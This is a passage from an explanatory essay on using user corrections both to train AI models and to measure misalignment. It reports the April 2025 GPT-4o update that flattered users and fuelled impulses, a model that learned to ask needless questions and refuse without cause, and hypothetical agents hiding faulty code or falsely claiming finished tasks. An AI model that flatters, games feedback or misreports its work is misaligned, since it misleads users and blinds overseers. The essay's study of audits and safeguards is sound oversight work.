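A model can also reduce corrections by asking more questions, but training it to do so can lead it to ask unnecessary ones elsewhere. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that was trained with simulated users who didn't always provide all the necessary information at first. The model then began to ask unnecessary questions in other conversations. Its developers reduced the problem by adding penalties for needless questions and unwarranted refusals. Meta's training on hearts, by contrast, roughly halved the number of follow-up questions, so whether a model asks more or fewer questions depends on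 what the company rewards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case of user ratings making a model more flattering. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Its training included a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

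Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery at that stage and released the update anyway. OpenAI used thumbs ratings as one of the measures in such trials and also as part of the new training reward. A model that had learned to win thumbs up would do well on that measure, so the trial was a poor check on whether the training had gone wrong.

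OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings, together with the update's changes to how the model used memory and recent information, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A correction usually identifies something the user wants changed, while a thumbs up records that they liked the reply. Corrections are probably harder to game than ratings when users can see the result, because a programmer will report that a program crashes even if the model flatters them. Corrections protect much less against flattery when people ask for advice or reassurance, because someone who is told they are right has no reason to correct the reply.

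### Using corrections for both purposes

The simplest way to protect the measure is to avoid training on it. In the OpenAI study of worsening sentiment, Sheahan writes that sentiment is "not treated as a goal or optimization target" and only helps the judges decide where to look. This rule is sensible, but Sheahan states it for only one signal in one study.

A company can also make corrections a worse measure without training on them. If it builds ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest corrections, it may pick the version that is best at keeping users from objecting. Han and colleagues suggest using predicted heart reactions to block bad releases, but only alongside other checks, such as safety and factual accuracy.

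Refusing to train on corrections would waste useful information. A company could argue that it can use corrections both to train a model and to measure misalignment if it keeps some users, periods or types of correction out of training and continues to audit random turns.

Holding out users or periods from training offers limited protection. If a model trained on corrections from 90% of users learns to flatter them, it will probably flatter the other 10% too, and their correction rate will also fall. This check mainly catches a model that has learned the habits of particular people. Holding out a month has the same limitation, and a company that retrains every few hours would have to stop retraining for that month.

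The company learns more by holding out a type of correction. Suppose it trains on complaints about faulty code but not on complaints that the agent falsely claimed to have finished. If complaints about faulty code fall by half and complaints about false claims rise, the agent may be hiding bad code instead of writing better code. But the company can't train on the complaints it holds out, which may be the ones it most wants to act on. The agent could also reduce both kinds of complaint by flattering users.

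Random audits are more reliable than user corrections because they don't depend on users noticing or objecting. Chen, Gul and colleagues had people check 1,000 messages from each round of their game. Auditors of an agent would need to see its tool calls, or a false booking confirmation would fool them as well as the user. Auditors should also take extra samples from users who may be vulnerable, since a random sample of 1,300 turns would include only about 26 from a group that makes up 2% of use. The company must keep the audit results out of training too, or the model may learn to satisfy the auditors.

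These audits could show whether training had spoiled the measure. The clearest evidence would be users correcting a smaller share of the turns that auditors find misaligned. For example, if users corrected 30% of those turns before training and 15% afterwards, a fall in the correction rate would partly reflect users leaving more misaligned turns uncorrected. Auditors would need about 120 misaligned turns from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, which means reading about 3,000 random turns per model if 4% are misaligned. If misaligned turns became rarer and users kept correcting 30% of them, the measure would still work.

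Companies can also watch for warning signs that are easier to check, such as corrections falling while users rewrite more of the agent's code, abandon more sessions or come back days later to report that the agent never did a task it had promised to do. But changes in users or tasks could produce the same pattern, so these signs can't show that training is responsible.

An experiment designed like Meta's heart experiment could help settle the question. A company could train several versions of a model that differ only in how much weight training puts on avoiding corrections, assign users to them at random and audit each version. If the versions trained with more weight on avoiding corrections received fewer of them but had just as many misaligned turns, that training would be the likely cause of the drop in corrections. Jackson and colleagues don't report an experiment like this for Composer,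 so we don't know how much of the 3.13% fall in dissatisfied messages came from better work.
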